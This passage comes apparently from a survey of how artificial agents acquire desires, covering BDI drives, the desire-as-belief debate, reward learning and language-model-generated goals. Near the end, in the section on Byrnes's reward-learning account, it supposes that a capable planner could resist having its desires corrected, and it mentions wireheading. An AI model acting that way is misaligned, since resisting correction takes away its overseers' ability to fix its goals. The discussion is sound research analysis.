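| Acquire data | Time since the last panoramic picture | Above 100 units | Take a new one |
| Communicate data | Free storage space | Below 10 units | Send pictures to the lander |
| Relocalise | Distance since the last position check | Above 60 units | Check position again |

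In Coddington's worked example, the rover starts with 100 units of charge and two goals from a science team, to photograph two objects. By the time it has photographed the first object, 116 units of time have passed, so the rover generates the goal of taking a panoramic picture. The planner adds this goal to the plan, and the rover takes the picture and sets off for the second object. On the way, its charge falls to 30, and it generates the goal of recharging.

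The route shows a weakness of fixed thresholds that Coddington doesn't mention. The rover has just driven through waypoint 5, which has one of the two chargers, with exactly 40 units left. Since 40 is not below the threshold, the rover drives on and forms the desire to recharge only at the next waypoint, after using ten more units.

Coddington does discuss the more dangerous problem of the rover running out of charge between generating a goal to recharge and reaching a charger. This can happen because the planner has no information about how much charge each action uses. The planner made it more likely by often putting the new goal at the end of the plan and by sometimes sending the rover back and forth between the same two waypoints.

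She therefore tried a second version that required the planner to keep every value within its threshold. The rover may drive to a waypoint only if it will still have enough charge when it gets there. Of three planners she tested, one reported that no plan existed, another stopped after 30 minutes without finding one, and the third found a plan that never let the battery run too low but included some unnecessary steps. But in this version the rover recharges only as part of a plan for some other goal, so it does nothing unless someone gives it a task. Coddington suggests a compromise in which the planner keeps charge and position within their thresholds while the other two motivations continue to generate goals. Battery charge, the standard example of a drive, would then no longer generate any goals.

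### The idle robot beside the charger

Wassel and Thomason object to fixed thresholds with a simpler case, in which a robot generates the goal of recharging whenever its battery falls below 50 per cent. The battery is at 90 per cent, and the robot is close to a charger with nothing important to do. Topping up would be sensible, but the rule does not generate that goal while the battery is above 50 per cent.

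They replace the threshold with a default rule:

```
D: charge is below 100% -> charge is higher in the near future
   (the priority rises as the charge falls)
```

The idle robot now recharges, because no other desire conflicts with its desire to recharge. If someone puts a parcel in its tray while its battery is at 90 per cent, recharging has a low priority and the robot delivers the parcel first. At 15 per cent, recharging may have the higher priority, in which case the robot recharges before delivering the parcel.

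Most of this improvement comes from letting the priority vary, which a threshold system could also do. Coddington already allows the importance of a motivation to depend on the situation. A rover with a threshold of 100 units and a motivation whose importance rose as its charge fell would behave much like Wassel and Thomason's robot, provided it had a working procedure for choosing among goals. For future work, Coddington also proposes adjusting the thresholds so that an agent with little to do generates more goals.

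The default rule's condition doesn't mention the charger, so an idle robot on the second floor with 99 per cent charge would set off for the dock in the basement, even if the trip used more charge than the robot had lost. To prevent this, the designer has to add a desire not to make pointless trips. The designer also has to decide how fast the priority should rise. Wassel and Thomason doubt that a single ranking can capture everything that goes into such priorities, including emotional strength, the value of the outcomes and the risks.

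Defaults can, however, express desires that are hard to express as a threshold on a number. One of Wassel and Thomason's examples is a traveller who wants to go to Chicago by bus or train if there are no flights.

### What a drive needs from its designer

Luck and d'Inverno separate motivations from goals more sharply. Greed is a motivation but not a goal, because it doesn't describe a state of the world to bring about. It may give an agent a reason to rob a bank, which is a goal. In their model, each motivation has a strength, which may be fixed or vary with the agent's condition and surroundings, as hunger does.

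The agent also has a store of possible goals. A function takes the agent's motivations, its existing goals and a set of new goals, and returns a number measuring how much achieving the new goals would satisfy the motivations. The agent adopts the set with the highest number and uses a similar calculation to decide which existing goals to drop. Luck and d'Inverno treat more elaborate mechanisms, including Norman and Long's earlier one, as versions of this general model.

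The greedy agent can therefore decide to rob a bank only if "rob a bank" is already in its store and the function gives it a high number. The model describes how to choose among possible desires but doesn't generate new ones.

*Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* adds social needs to the physiological ones, along with secondary drives that derive from the primary ones. An agent with these drives might want company as well as electricity, but the wider range still doesn't explain where its primary drives come from.

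Drives end the regress, because a low battery reading is a fact about the machine and not another desire. But the reading doesn't by itself make recharging desirable. The designer has to attach the goal of recharging to it, and could have attached a different goal. A robot that wants umbrellas whenever its battery reading is an even number also has a drive, because an internal variable gives rise to its goal.

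### Beliefs that activate desires

Many desires seem to start with a belief. Someone hears that a friend is in hospital and wants to visit. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, a talk they published as an article of the same name (2007), hold that an agent cannot activate, keep or pursue any goal without beliefs that support it. They describe four stages that take a desire to the point of action. Here they are for a woman who finds snow on her garden path:

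| Stage | Beliefs that matter | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Beliefs that prompt the goal | She sees the snow | Active goal, or desire |
| Evaluation | The goal is already met, will come about by itself, or is impossible | She has no such belief, since she doesn't expect a thaw | Pursuable goal |
| Deliberation | Costs, conflicts with other goals, value and urgency | Clearing the path takes half an hour, and a visitor is due at noon | Chosen goal |
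| Checking | Her abilities, the conditions, and what action would work | She has a shovel and knows how to use it | Executive goal |

A goal passes the evaluation stage unless the agent holds certain beliefs. The woman can keep wanting a clear path even if she isn't sure she can shift the ice underneath, as long as she doesn't believe it is impossible. This resembles the weak realism of the BDI logics.

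Paglieri and Castelfranchi distinguish several ways goals can conflict at the deliberation stage. Two goals may describe states that can't both be true, or there may not be enough time or money for both. They may also be two means to the same end, so that pursuing both would be a waste. If the woman has already paid a neighbour's son to clear the path, for example, she doesn't need to do it herself.

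Paglieri and Castelfranchi then use the stages to define intentions in terms of goals and beliefs. The woman intends to have a clear path later today if she has chosen both the goal of a clear path and the goal of shovelling, and believes that shovelling will clear the path. Bratman treated intention as an attitude in its own right. They agree that it is distinctive but think it can be defined from simpler parts.

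Other researchers have used the four stages in work on negotiation, included in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021). When an agent has to choose between threats to two equally important goals of its opponent, it considers what stage each goal has reached, since threatening a goal that the opponent has already achieved would be useless.

The model explains less about how desires begin. Paglieri and Castelfranchi describe two kinds of belief that can activate one. A triggering belief does so through an existing association, such as the woman's association between snow on the path and clearing it. A tenant who has never had to clear a path may see the same snow without wanting to clear it. A conditional belief activates a goal that already has a condition attached, so someone who wants an umbrella if it rains will want one on learning that it is raining. In both cases the belief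 determines when the desire becomes active, but the agent was already disposed to have it.

*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the belief that a store is open affects a desire to buy groceries. Someone with a full fridge could have the same belief without wanting groceries. Paglieri and Castelfranchi themselves list the role of factors other than beliefs, such as an emotion that activates a goal, as an open problem.

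### Is wanting something the same as believing it good?

A bolder proposal is that an agent wants something exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good. It could then acquire a basic desire just by finding out what is good, without needing a prior disposition.

*Desire as belief* (Lewis, 1999; first published in 1988) describes a case that seems to support this. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates. Neiss is an old friend of yours and easy to work with. Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane, against all your desires, because you believe that hiring him would be best. Lewis defends the view, named after David Hume, that only desires move people to act. He replies that you do desire to hire the best candidate, but this desire is "cold", meaning that you feel no enthusiasm.

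He also tried to prove that the proposal conflicts with the standard way of updating beliefs. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, sets out the argument, which uses two assumptions:

```
Desire as belief:  how much you desire A  =  how probable you
                   think it is that A is good
Invariance:        learning that A is true doesn't change how
                   much you desire A
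```

Let A be that Neiss gets the job. Suppose you think it equally likely that he will and that he won't, and equally likely that it would be good and that it wouldn't, with no connection between the two. You then learn that at least one of these is true: Neiss gets the job, or his getting it would be good. This rules out one of the four possibilities, and the other three remain equally likely:

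| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neiss is hired, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss is hired, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss is not hired, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss is not hired, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that hiring him is good is now 2/3, so by desire as belief you desire it to degree 2/3. You then learn that he has been hired. Only the first two possibilities remain, so the probability that it is good falls to 1/2, and your desire falls with it. But by invariance, your desire can't change. So at least one of the two assumptions must be false, and Lewis rejected desire as belief.

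Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, reject invariance instead. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which one can read a statement's desirability as how welcome the news of its truth would be. You might be delighted to hear that Neiss has the job. But the more certain of it you already are, the less you learn from hearing it, and if you are sure, you learn nothing. The statement's desirability therefore changes with its probability, so invariance is false in Jeffrey's theory.

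Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, focus on what a person learns. The sentence "Neiss gets the job, or it would be good if he did" mixes a plain fact with a judgement of value. They show that both assumptions can hold if a person learns only plain facts and those facts have no bearing on the person's beliefs about value. But they think the most defensible version of desire as belief covers only complete descriptions of the facts. "Neiss gets the job" leaves almost everything else open, so this version wouldn't apply to it or to most of what people ordinarily want.

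Campbell argues that Lewis misunderstood what it means for A to be good. He shows that if desire as belief is true, the probability that A is good must equal the probability that things turn out well *given* A. Calculating this probability already means assuming that Neiss is hired, so learning that he has been hired doesn't change it. Lewis could answer with an earlier result of his that purports to show that no statement's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument, and that philosophers dispute the earlier result.

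In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek suggest switching to causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about rather than what it is evidence for. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, responds that Lewis's argument still works in most versions of that theory, and that there are separate objections to the version where it fails.

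The most promising replacement comes from Broome (1991), who argues in *Desire, belief and expectation* that a rational person desires something in proportion to its *expected* goodness. If you think Neiss is equally likely to be an excellent colleague, worth 10, or a mediocre one, worth 4, you should desire his appointment to degree 7. Bradley and Stefánsson find that desire as belief fails, even without invariance, if things can only be good or not good. Versions with many degrees of goodness, including Broome's, are consistent with decision theory as long as the content of a claim about value isn't fixed. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) explore a related solution, in which the goodness of something depends partly on the agent's state of mind.

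Even if one of these replies succeeds, it doesn't show that beliefs are the source of desires. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the thesis requires a rational person's desires to match their beliefs about value, but the person could adjust either one to achieve this. "Good" could also mean "satisfies my desires", in which case the person needs to have desires before there is anything to believe about what is good. Alex Gregory's book *Desire as Belief* (2021) defends the stronger claim that a desire is just a belief with a certain normative content. Every desire would then originate in a belief, but one would still have to explain how an agent comes to believe that anything is good.

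### Believing that something brings a reward

A recent agent logic avoids this last problem by assuming the answer. In *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (2024), de Lima, Lorini and colleagues define an agent's desires from its list of beliefs:

```
The agent desires p       if it believes "if p, then I get a reward"
The agent is averse to p  if it believes "if p, then I get a punishment"
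```

If a robot comes to believe that a full battery brings a reward, it will want a full battery, and nobody has to enter that desire separately. The logic also allows for conflicting desires. A smoker can believe that smoking brings him both pleasure and pain, so he is attracted to it and repelled by it without holding contradictory beliefs.

The logic treats reward and punishment as basic symbols, so it doesn't determine what the agent finds rewarding. If a designer rewarded the robot for each umbrella, the robot could learn this and want umbrellas because it correctly believes they bring rewards. De Lima and colleagues describe their definition as a version of desire as belief. They leave to future work whether Bradley and List's separation of facts from values would protect the definition from Lewis's argument.

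### Discovering goals by watching oneself

Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, start with a program that only follows instructions and has no goals, drives or other motives. They add procedures that let it observe its own behaviour and work out what goals would explain that behaviour.

Their agent has three components. The executor carries out a task that someone has programmed, without representing any goal. The observer records each action and the state of the world after it. The adopter uses what the observer has learned to shape the agent's later behaviour.

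To find the agent's goals, the observer compares the final states of many runs of the same task. It ignores facts that are true at every moment of every run, and it keeps those that are true at the end of every run. For the delivery robot, three runs might end like this:

```
Run 1:  parcel delivered, tray empty, robot on floor 2, lights on
Run 2:  parcel delivered, tray empty, robot on floor 3, lights off
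Run 3:  parcel delivered, tray empty, robot on floor 2, lights off

Goal:   parcel delivered, tray empty
```

In Botelho and colleagues' example, a robot welds panels to car doors and fits the doors to cars. It concludes that it is trying to bring about a state in which the panels are on the doors and the doors are on the car. It also learns that it has to weld a panel before fitting the door, because it can't reach the panel afterwards. It can then recognise that a broken welding station is bad for its goals and that the car's paint is irrelevant to them.

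The procedure assumes that a successful run ends when the agent has achieved its goals, so it would be hard to apply to a robot whose task, such as keeping a room warm, has no natural end. It can also get the goal wrong if the observer includes a failed run. If the delivery robot gives up halfway in one of the runs, "parcel delivered" is no longer true at the end of every run and drops out of the goal.

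Side effects cause the opposite mistake. If the robot starts every delivery with a full battery, "battery partly used" is true at the end of every run but not at the beginning, so the observer counts it as part of the goal. The robot then concludes that it wants a partly used battery, much as some logics imply that the dentist's patient wants pain.

Botelho and colleagues say that it doesn't matter for their purpose whether the agent really has the goals it discovers. An observer can describe a thermostat as wanting a certain temperature, and their agent describes itself in the same way. The goals affect what the agent does only once it adopts them. Botelho and colleagues report building an agent that did this with a planning algorithm. A delivery robot that adopted the goal "parcel delivered" might look for another way upstairs when the lift broke, whereas the original program would have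 failed.

They present this as an advance on theories in which every new goal depends on an earlier goal or drive. The agent does start without a stored goal, but its executor already performs a task that a programmer chose, and the observer can discover only what that task tends to produce. For example, if the programmer had written a routine for collecting umbrellas, the robot would discover a desire for umbrellas.

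The agent also needs a reason to adopt the goals it discovers. Botelho and colleagues cite a principle from Conte and Castelfranchi that an agent adopts a goal only if it believes this will serve a goal it already has. Under this principle, an agent that starts with no goals could never adopt one. It therefore has to adopt the goals it discovers without such a reason, because someone has programmed it to.

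## Desires that are learned or written by a language model

Botelho and colleagues' observer compares records of what an agent has done to work out its goals. Machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from data, could also supply desires in other ways. In October 2025, Agiollo and Omicini published a survey of how researchers had added machine learning to each part of a BDI agent.

They ran four queries on five bibliographic search engines, went through the first five pages of results each time, and followed up references in earlier surveys. They ended up with 98 works. Many of these never mention BDI, but describe agents with recognisably similar parts. A work could count under more than one part:

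| Part of the agent | Works using machine learning |
|---|---|
| Representing beliefs | 46 |
| Revising beliefs | 7 |
| Representing desires | 6 |
| Generating options from beliefs and intentions | 0 |

The count of six is uncertain because the accompanying table lists 15 works. The table includes agents that record their experience in writing and consult it when planning. Agiollo and Omicini say that most of these works hardly discuss desires.

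The zero concerns the options function in line 6 of the control loop. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers have avoided using learning for this function because options should fit the agent's beliefs, and a learned model can't guarantee this. They also note that many newer agents go from input to action in one learned process, so any generation of options is implicit. The zero therefore means that they found no separate learned component for generating options, though learned agents may still generate them implicitly.

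Several systems from 2026 do have such a component. Their contribution is clearer if we separate three tasks that the literature often groups together: working out what someone else wants, turning a person's request into a goal, and producing desires for the agent itself. Only the last would fill the gap in the options function.

### Working out what someone else wants

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to explain others' behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Several works on learned desires try to give a machine this ability. A well-known example is ToMnet, a neural network that Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in 2018. ToMnet learns from the behaviour of many agents, so it can predict what a new agent will do after seeing a little of its behaviour. But it summarises each agent as a list of numbers, and nobody can tell which of them, if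 any, stand for desires.

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) separate beliefs from desires. They simulate pedestrians on a map with 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to get food and places to attend class. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five destinations are closed. For each trip, the simulator picks a category according to the pedestrian's preferences, then a destination in it that the pedestrian believes is open, and then a nearly direct route.

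The model's input is ten of the pedestrian's other trips, five recent trips, and the start of the current trip. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences from the ten trips. It then estimates beliefs by comparing those trips with the recent ones, since someone who has stopped going to a favourite café may think it has closed. It predicts the destination from these estimates and the path so far. During training, the model learns from the true preferences and beliefs, which the simulator supplies.

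Halfway through a trip, the model predicted the right destination 36 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for a statistical method that was given the rules by which the pedestrians choose routes. Doering and colleagues also trained a similar network on the same labels but let it predict destinations without using the estimated beliefs and desires. On combinations of false beliefs that were new to both networks, the original model was right 34 per cent of the time at the halfway point and the other network 28 per cent.

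The structured model also lets a researcher change an estimated desire and see how the prediction changes. When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's preferences with a desire for one other category, the probability of destinations in that category rose by 34 percentage points on average. Changing beliefs had much less effect. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 points.

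One reason may be that the belief estimates are poor. The model correctly judges whether a destination is believed open or closed in 76 per cent of cases. A program that always answered "open" would be right in at least 79 per cent, because at most five of the 24 destinations are ever believed closed, though the model does identify some of those.

In a harder test, Doering and colleagues made the same change of desire in the model and in the simulated pedestrian. Their destinations then matched in 9 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the set-up. This is better than chance but far too low to reliably predict what a person with different desires would do.

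All of this concerns desires that already exist. The simulated pedestrians got their preferences from a random draw, and the model can describe them only in terms of the six categories, so it would misclassify a pedestrian who goes out to collect umbrellas. A delivery robot using this model might predict that someone in the corridor is heading for the kitchen, but the prediction wouldn't give the robot a new desire.

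### Turning a request into a goal

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, which makes it good at interpreting ordinary speech. Agiollo and Omicini describe two 2025 projects, one by Frering and colleagues and one by Gatti and colleagues, in which a language model turns a person's request into a desire that a BDI agent can store. Ordinary symbolic rules then choose the plan. If someone said "Could you run this up to Maria before lunch?", the delivery robot might store the goal of getting the parcel to room 214.

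This makes the robot easier to instruct, but a person still supplies the goal, as book buyers did when they typed their orders into Braubach and Pokahr's market.

Sometimes an agent must both infer a person's desires and turn them into goals. *Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Embodied Agent-Human Adaptation* (2025) describes a simulated user who wants a snack. The user has hidden levels of hunger, thirst and fondness for sweets, fruit and alcohol, each set to "not", "somewhat" or "very". A language model picks goals for the user that match these levels, but the user may only hint at them. The agent helping the user must work out the desires before it has a definite goal to pursue. It then pursues that goal because its designers gave it the task of helping.

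### A language model in place of the options function

*POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of arguments on social media, comes much closer to what the survey found missing. It uses a language model to play each user of Weibo, a Chinese social network. The simulated user has beliefs about who it is, how it tends to think, what has happened and how it feels. At every step, one call to the language model updates these beliefs, another produces desires, and further reasoning turns the desires into an action such as a like or a comment.

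The desire step works like this:

```
Input:    the user's current beliefs, posts it has just seen,
          and outside events
Choices:  emotional venting, entertainment, self-expression,
          social approval, social connection, justice
          advocacy, information seeking
Output:   some of these, each with a label from
          "very low" to "very high"
```

The choices above are for ordinary users, and opinion leaders have a slightly different list that includes influencing others. Suppose a user who already distrusts a restaurant chain reads that it has been serving prepared food, and gets angry. The language model might return "emotional venting, very high" and "justice advocacy, medium", and the user might then post a short, furious comment.

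This is a learned options function in the survey's sense, except that its inputs don't include the user's existing intentions. It resembles Luck and d'Inverno's store of possible goals, because the designers decide what a user can want and the program selects which of those desires apply. For example, the list has no suitable entry for a Weibo user who wants to sell umbrellas to the people arguing.

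Zhang, Qiao and colleagues first compared POSIM with three simpler designs by running 500 simulated users through 12 rounds. A language model then graded how well the users' behaviour followed from their reasoning. POSIM scored 4.64 out of 5. A design that reasoned about beliefs, desires and actions in a single response scored 3.09, and one that went straight to an action scored 1.47.

These scores are weak evidence because the grader was instructed to judge whether behaviour traces back to "independently modeled cognitive motivations", which POSIM has by design and the others don't. In a related test of whether users made stable decisions, the grader's prompt included the architecture's name.

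The comparison with real posts from three Weibo controversies is more informative. For one of these, an argument over a public figure's luxury earrings, the researchers also ran POSIM without its desire step. The match between the simulated and real mix of irrational, rational and neutral posts fell from 0.79 to 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match, and the error in average sentiment rose from 0.03 to 0.08. Removing the belief step worsened both measures by less.

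The desire step seems to make the posts as a whole more realistic, at least for this event. But removing it also removes suggestions such as "emotional venting" from the prompt, which might make any user's posts angrier. A control could keep the step but shuffle the desires among the users. If the posts remained just as realistic, it wouldn't matter much which user had which desire.

Other recent systems give the language model different inputs. In *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), a simulation of social ties, motivations such as family recognition depend partly on an agent's social position. *Who and Where Am I?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) places a humanoid figure in an unfamiliar simulated building. A language model generates temporary desires, such as to get some food or take a break, from the figure's beliefs about its surroundings and a written profile of its profession, personality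 and other lasting characteristics. If the figure believes it can satisfy the desire, it acts, and otherwise it explores.

A language model avoids Thomason's problem of having too many desire rules to enter by hand, because it has learned from human writing what different people tend to want and when. A designer can describe an agent as "a retired dancer who hates mess", and the model can infer that she might want to tidy the kitchen.

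But a person still writes the profile, and the language model fills in the rest from what other people have written. If the profile described an eccentric who wants umbrellas whenever his battery reading is an even number, the model would presumably give him that desire at those times.

### Reward as a source of desires

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward that measures how well it did, and adjusts itself to get more reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (Byrnes, 2021) explains how this could give desires to "model-based" agents, which learn how the world works and use that knowledge to plan ahead.

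Byrnes pictures the agent as a planner, which acts on its desires but starts with none, and a "little demon" that can edit those desires. Whenever the planner wants something more or less than the reward warrants, the demon changes the desire to reduce the difference. For example, if the planner gives an outcome 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon makes that outcome less desirable.

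Suppose the delivery robot gets 10 points of reward for each parcel it delivers, the first time by chance, and each correction closes half the gap:

| Delivery | Desire before | Reward | Desire after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | 8.75 |

After a few more deliveries, the robot wants to deliver parcels nearly as much as the reward warrants. It can now plan a delivery because it wants the parcel delivered, without considering the reward.

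Byrnes argues that the robot need not come to want the reward itself and treat parcels only as a way of getting it. Suppose the robot learns, after a hundred deliveries, that its reward is a number stored in its memory. By then it already expects the right reward from each delivery, so the demon has no error to correct and no reason to make the number desirable. Byrnes compares the robot to a child who likes candy and later learns that candy causes certain signals in the brain, but doesn't start to want the signals.

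In de Lima and colleagues' logic, a robot that believed a high number in memory brought reward would immediately want one. But for Byrnes, only the demon's corrections can create that desire, so the belief isn't enough.

The robot could still come to want reward to some extent. The demon doesn't understand the world, so when an unexpected reward arrives, it may simply adjust the desirability of whatever the planner is thinking about. If the planner is thinking about the number in memory, the robot will start to want a high number. Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak desire for reward, which competes with other desires, from a strong one, where the agent cares only about reward. He thinks the weak form is more likely. His argument doesn't apply to a planner designed specifically to maximise reward.

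Byrnes supports this picture with an account of how the human brain learns, not with an experiment on an artificial agent. If he is right, his account partly explains where desires come from, which the BDI control loop leaves out. The robot's desire for deliveries is basic, but something in the robot's past caused it. Two robots with identical programs could want different things if different actions had brought them reward.

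The designer here only has to score outcomes, whereas the designer of a drive has to attach a particular goal to it. The robot may therefore acquire desires that nobody listed. Some of these will be mistakes, as when a robot that is often thinking about the lift when it gets its reward comes to enjoy riding in lifts. The designer still chooses what to reward, and could choose something arbitrary, such as umbrellas.

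The main drawback is that the desires become hard to read. A Jadex programmer can open a file and see the agent's initial goals. In Byrnes's agent, the desires are part of a large learned function that scores each possible plan. An engineer could find this function in the computer's memory without being able to tell what it makes the agent want.

The scores may also be inconsistent, since the same plan can score high when the agent thinks about it one way and low when it thinks about it another way. In a default logic, the smoker's two desires are separate rules that anyone can read, but with scores the conflict might not show until the agent has considered smoking in both ways.

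Correcting a bad desire could also be harder. A programmer can delete a desire from a list, but a capable planner that knew its desires were being corrected might try to prevent it, just as someone who loves their children wouldn't want to be changed to stop loving them. Byrnes expects this resistance by default, unless the agent has also come to want the corrections to continue.

As a partial remedy, he suggests that the demon could train several dozen separate predictions about a plan, such as how likely it is to lead to eating, and combine them into a score with a simple formula. People could then read and change the formula, though they would still have to trust the learned predictions.

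### Keeping explicit goals beside learned components

Another way to keep desires readable is to let a learned component propose goals but store and check them in symbolic form. For option generation, Agiollo and Omicini recommend that a language model produce the options and a symbolic program test whether they are valid. For agents in general, *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) similarly recommends letting a generative model suggest beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules determine what the agent adopts, when it has to reconsider and when a person must approve.

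*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent called ValuePlanner. Its designers give it preset weights on seven values, such as achievement, pleasure and looking after the home, instead of instructions to follow. A language model proposes goals that would serve these values and then, given a second prompt, criticizes the proposals. A conventional planning program then looks for a sequence of actions that achieves each goal.

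The language model has to state each goal as a lasting condition, such as a cup being full, and leave out steps such as turning on the tap. De Boer and colleagues call such conditions goals-to-be and such steps goals-to-do. If the planning program proves that no plan exists, the goal is unreachable under the agent's description of the room, and the language model has to identify the mistake. For example, the goal may have been for a plate to be on a cupboard when it should have been for the plate to be inside.

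These checks rule out impossible goals but not pointless ones. For example, the planning program would accept a plan to move every umbrella in the house into the bath, so only the values and the criticism prompt could prevent it.

Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, think that explicit goals are not enough. They criticise BDI for not explaining where desires come from, and earlier language-model agents for having desires that exist only as text produced by a prompt. In their design for a conversational agent, a program keeps a lasting record of needs, such as being competent or reducing uncertainty, and these needs influence which action it selects. Someone who wanted to know why the agent had made a remark could then trace it back to the record instead of asking the language model for an explanation.

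### Whether the label drives the behaviour

Their criticism is an objection to every system in which a language model writes down its own desires. The label "justice advocacy, high" might be plausible text that doesn't influence what the agent does next.

There is some evidence for this worry. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) tested language models playing human characters in the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, who may return some of it. The models' stated beliefs about people's behaviour systematically differed from how their characters behaved. More capable models may do better. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a single number for how strongly a model believes something can predict its various responses, and concluded that "belief" is a useful concept for predicting highly capable models in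 settings like those tested. But both papers are about beliefs, and a model could have consistent beliefs without consistent desires.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to desire. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models mostly gave stable ratings when asked again. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks, and the tasks they consistently chose had ratings about 12 points higher on average than the ones they rejected. The ratings also correlated moderately, between 0.33 and 0.41, with how well the models did the tasks.

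This shows that the ratings carry information about behaviour, but not that they cause it. Something a model has learned about tedious tasks might lead it both to give counting to a billion a low rating and to avoid doing it. Nahum and colleagues also found that telling a model there was no point in trying hard lowered both its rating and its effort, but the instruction could have reduced the effort directly rather than by lowering the rating.

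A better test is to change only the label and see whether the behaviour changes, as Doering and colleagues did with their pedestrians. The result should depend partly on what information the next stage receives. In POSIM, the stage that chooses an action receives the user's beliefs and recent posts as well as the desires, so it could write an angry comment just because the beliefs include anger, regardless of the desires. Lu and colleagues' humanoid has the same weakness, because its intentions depend on its profile and beliefs as well as its current desire.

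In ValuePlanner, the planning program works only towards the goal it is given. If the language model sets a full cup as the goal, the plan has to fill the cup, so the goal drives the agent's behaviour. The values are less closely tied to behaviour, because the language model could give a high weight to looking after the home as its reason and still propose an afternoon of music. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore measure separately whether the agent's behaviour matches the values they assigned to it.

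## How strong a desire is and how its strength changes

The control loop returns desires as an unranked set, so the delivery robot needed a programmer's rule to choose between the parcel and the charging dock. Many later designs give each desire a strength, which may be a number, a rank or a label, such as the "very high" that POSIM's language model writes next to a desire. Strengths let an agent compare its desires, but it isn't obvious what they measure.

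### What the number could measure

The simplest answer is that a desire's strength is its tendency to produce action. *Dimensions of Desire* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, raises a problem for this answer. If the strongest desire is by definition the one that people act on, then it is true that people always act on their strongest desires, given their beliefs, but this explains nothing. Suppose the robot goes to the dock instead of room 214. We might say it wanted the charge more, but our only evidence is that it went to the dock.

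A commenter on the post replies that physics has similar principles. If a body's acceleration doesn't match the known forces on it, physicists assume another force is acting, which is how they came to postulate dark matter. The author answers that the physical law has enough support to outweigh a stray measurement, and doubts that the thesis about desires predicts more than the weaker claim that desires motivate people.

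Inferring strengths from choices avoids the circle if those strengths predict other choices. Someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over juice should pick tea over juice, and this prediction could be wrong. In an agent program, an engineer can also read the stored strength before the agent acts.

Strength could instead mean how strongly a person feels drawn to something, which is probably closer to the ordinary meaning. Dubois, Lorini and Prade, in *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, follow John Locke in holding that a desire motivates people because imagining what they want gives them pleasure in advance. But people don't always act on their strongest desires in this sense, since they sometimes resist what tempts them most. It is also hard to say what it would be for a delivery robot to feel drawn to something.

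Finally, strength could mean expected value, or how good an outcome would be, averaged over the ways it might turn out. On Broome's account, a rational person's desires are proportional to expected goodness. The strength of a desire then looks much like what decision theorists call utility.

### Strength and utility

A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is, and decision theory ranks actions by their expected utility. Desire strengths differ from utilities in several ways.

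A utility covers everything good and bad about an outcome, while a desire may concern only one aspect of it. Rens and Moodley give the example of a planetary rover that should keep out of damp places so that its parts don't rust. A single reward function can include this along with the rover's other objectives, but the rover then has to consider them all at once and can't concentrate on one for a while.

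Utility and desire strength can also change in opposite directions. A full battery has higher utility for a robot than an empty one because the robot is better off with it, but the robot's desire to charge is weakest when the battery is full.

Expected utility also requires a scale that measures how much each outcome is worth, not just how the outcomes rank. A half chance of an outcome worth 10 is as good as a certain outcome worth 5 only if the numbers measure amounts. An agent can rank a "very high" desire above a "medium" one, but it can't calculate half of "very high".

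### Liking and rejecting by degrees

Casali, Godo and Sierra, in *A graded BDI agent model to represent and reason about preferences*, give beliefs, desires and intentions numbers between 0 and 1. Each possible outcome gets one number for how much the agent likes it and another for how much the agent rejects it. In their example, María lives in Buenos Aires and wants a few days' holiday. She tells a software agent what she would like:

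```
Likes:    rafting                     0.6
          a mountain place            0.8
          climbing                    at least as much as
                                      a mountain place
Rejects:  going more than 1,000 km    0.7
```

The agent infers that María desires climbing to a degree of at least 0.8. It also gives rafting at a mountain place at least 0.8, because in this logic adding something to a desired outcome never makes it less desirable. María would especially enjoy this combination, so she raises its degree to 0.95. "A mountain place or rafting" gets only 0.6, the lower of the degrees for the two options, because she might end up with just the rafting.

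María's liking for a trip to a mountain place more than 1,000 kilometres away is 0.8, and her rejection of it is 0.7. Casali and colleagues regard this as correct, because she likes one part of the trip very much and strongly rejects another. Subtracting the rejection from the liking would leave 0.1, which would make her look nearly indifferent.

These strengths ignore cost and difficulty, which affect only the strength of an intention:

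```
intention  =  h( r × (u(d) − c) )

d   how much the agent desires the goal
u   converts that into what the user would pay for it
c   the cost of the plan
r   how probable the agent thinks it is that the plan works
h   rescales the result to a number between 0 and 1
```

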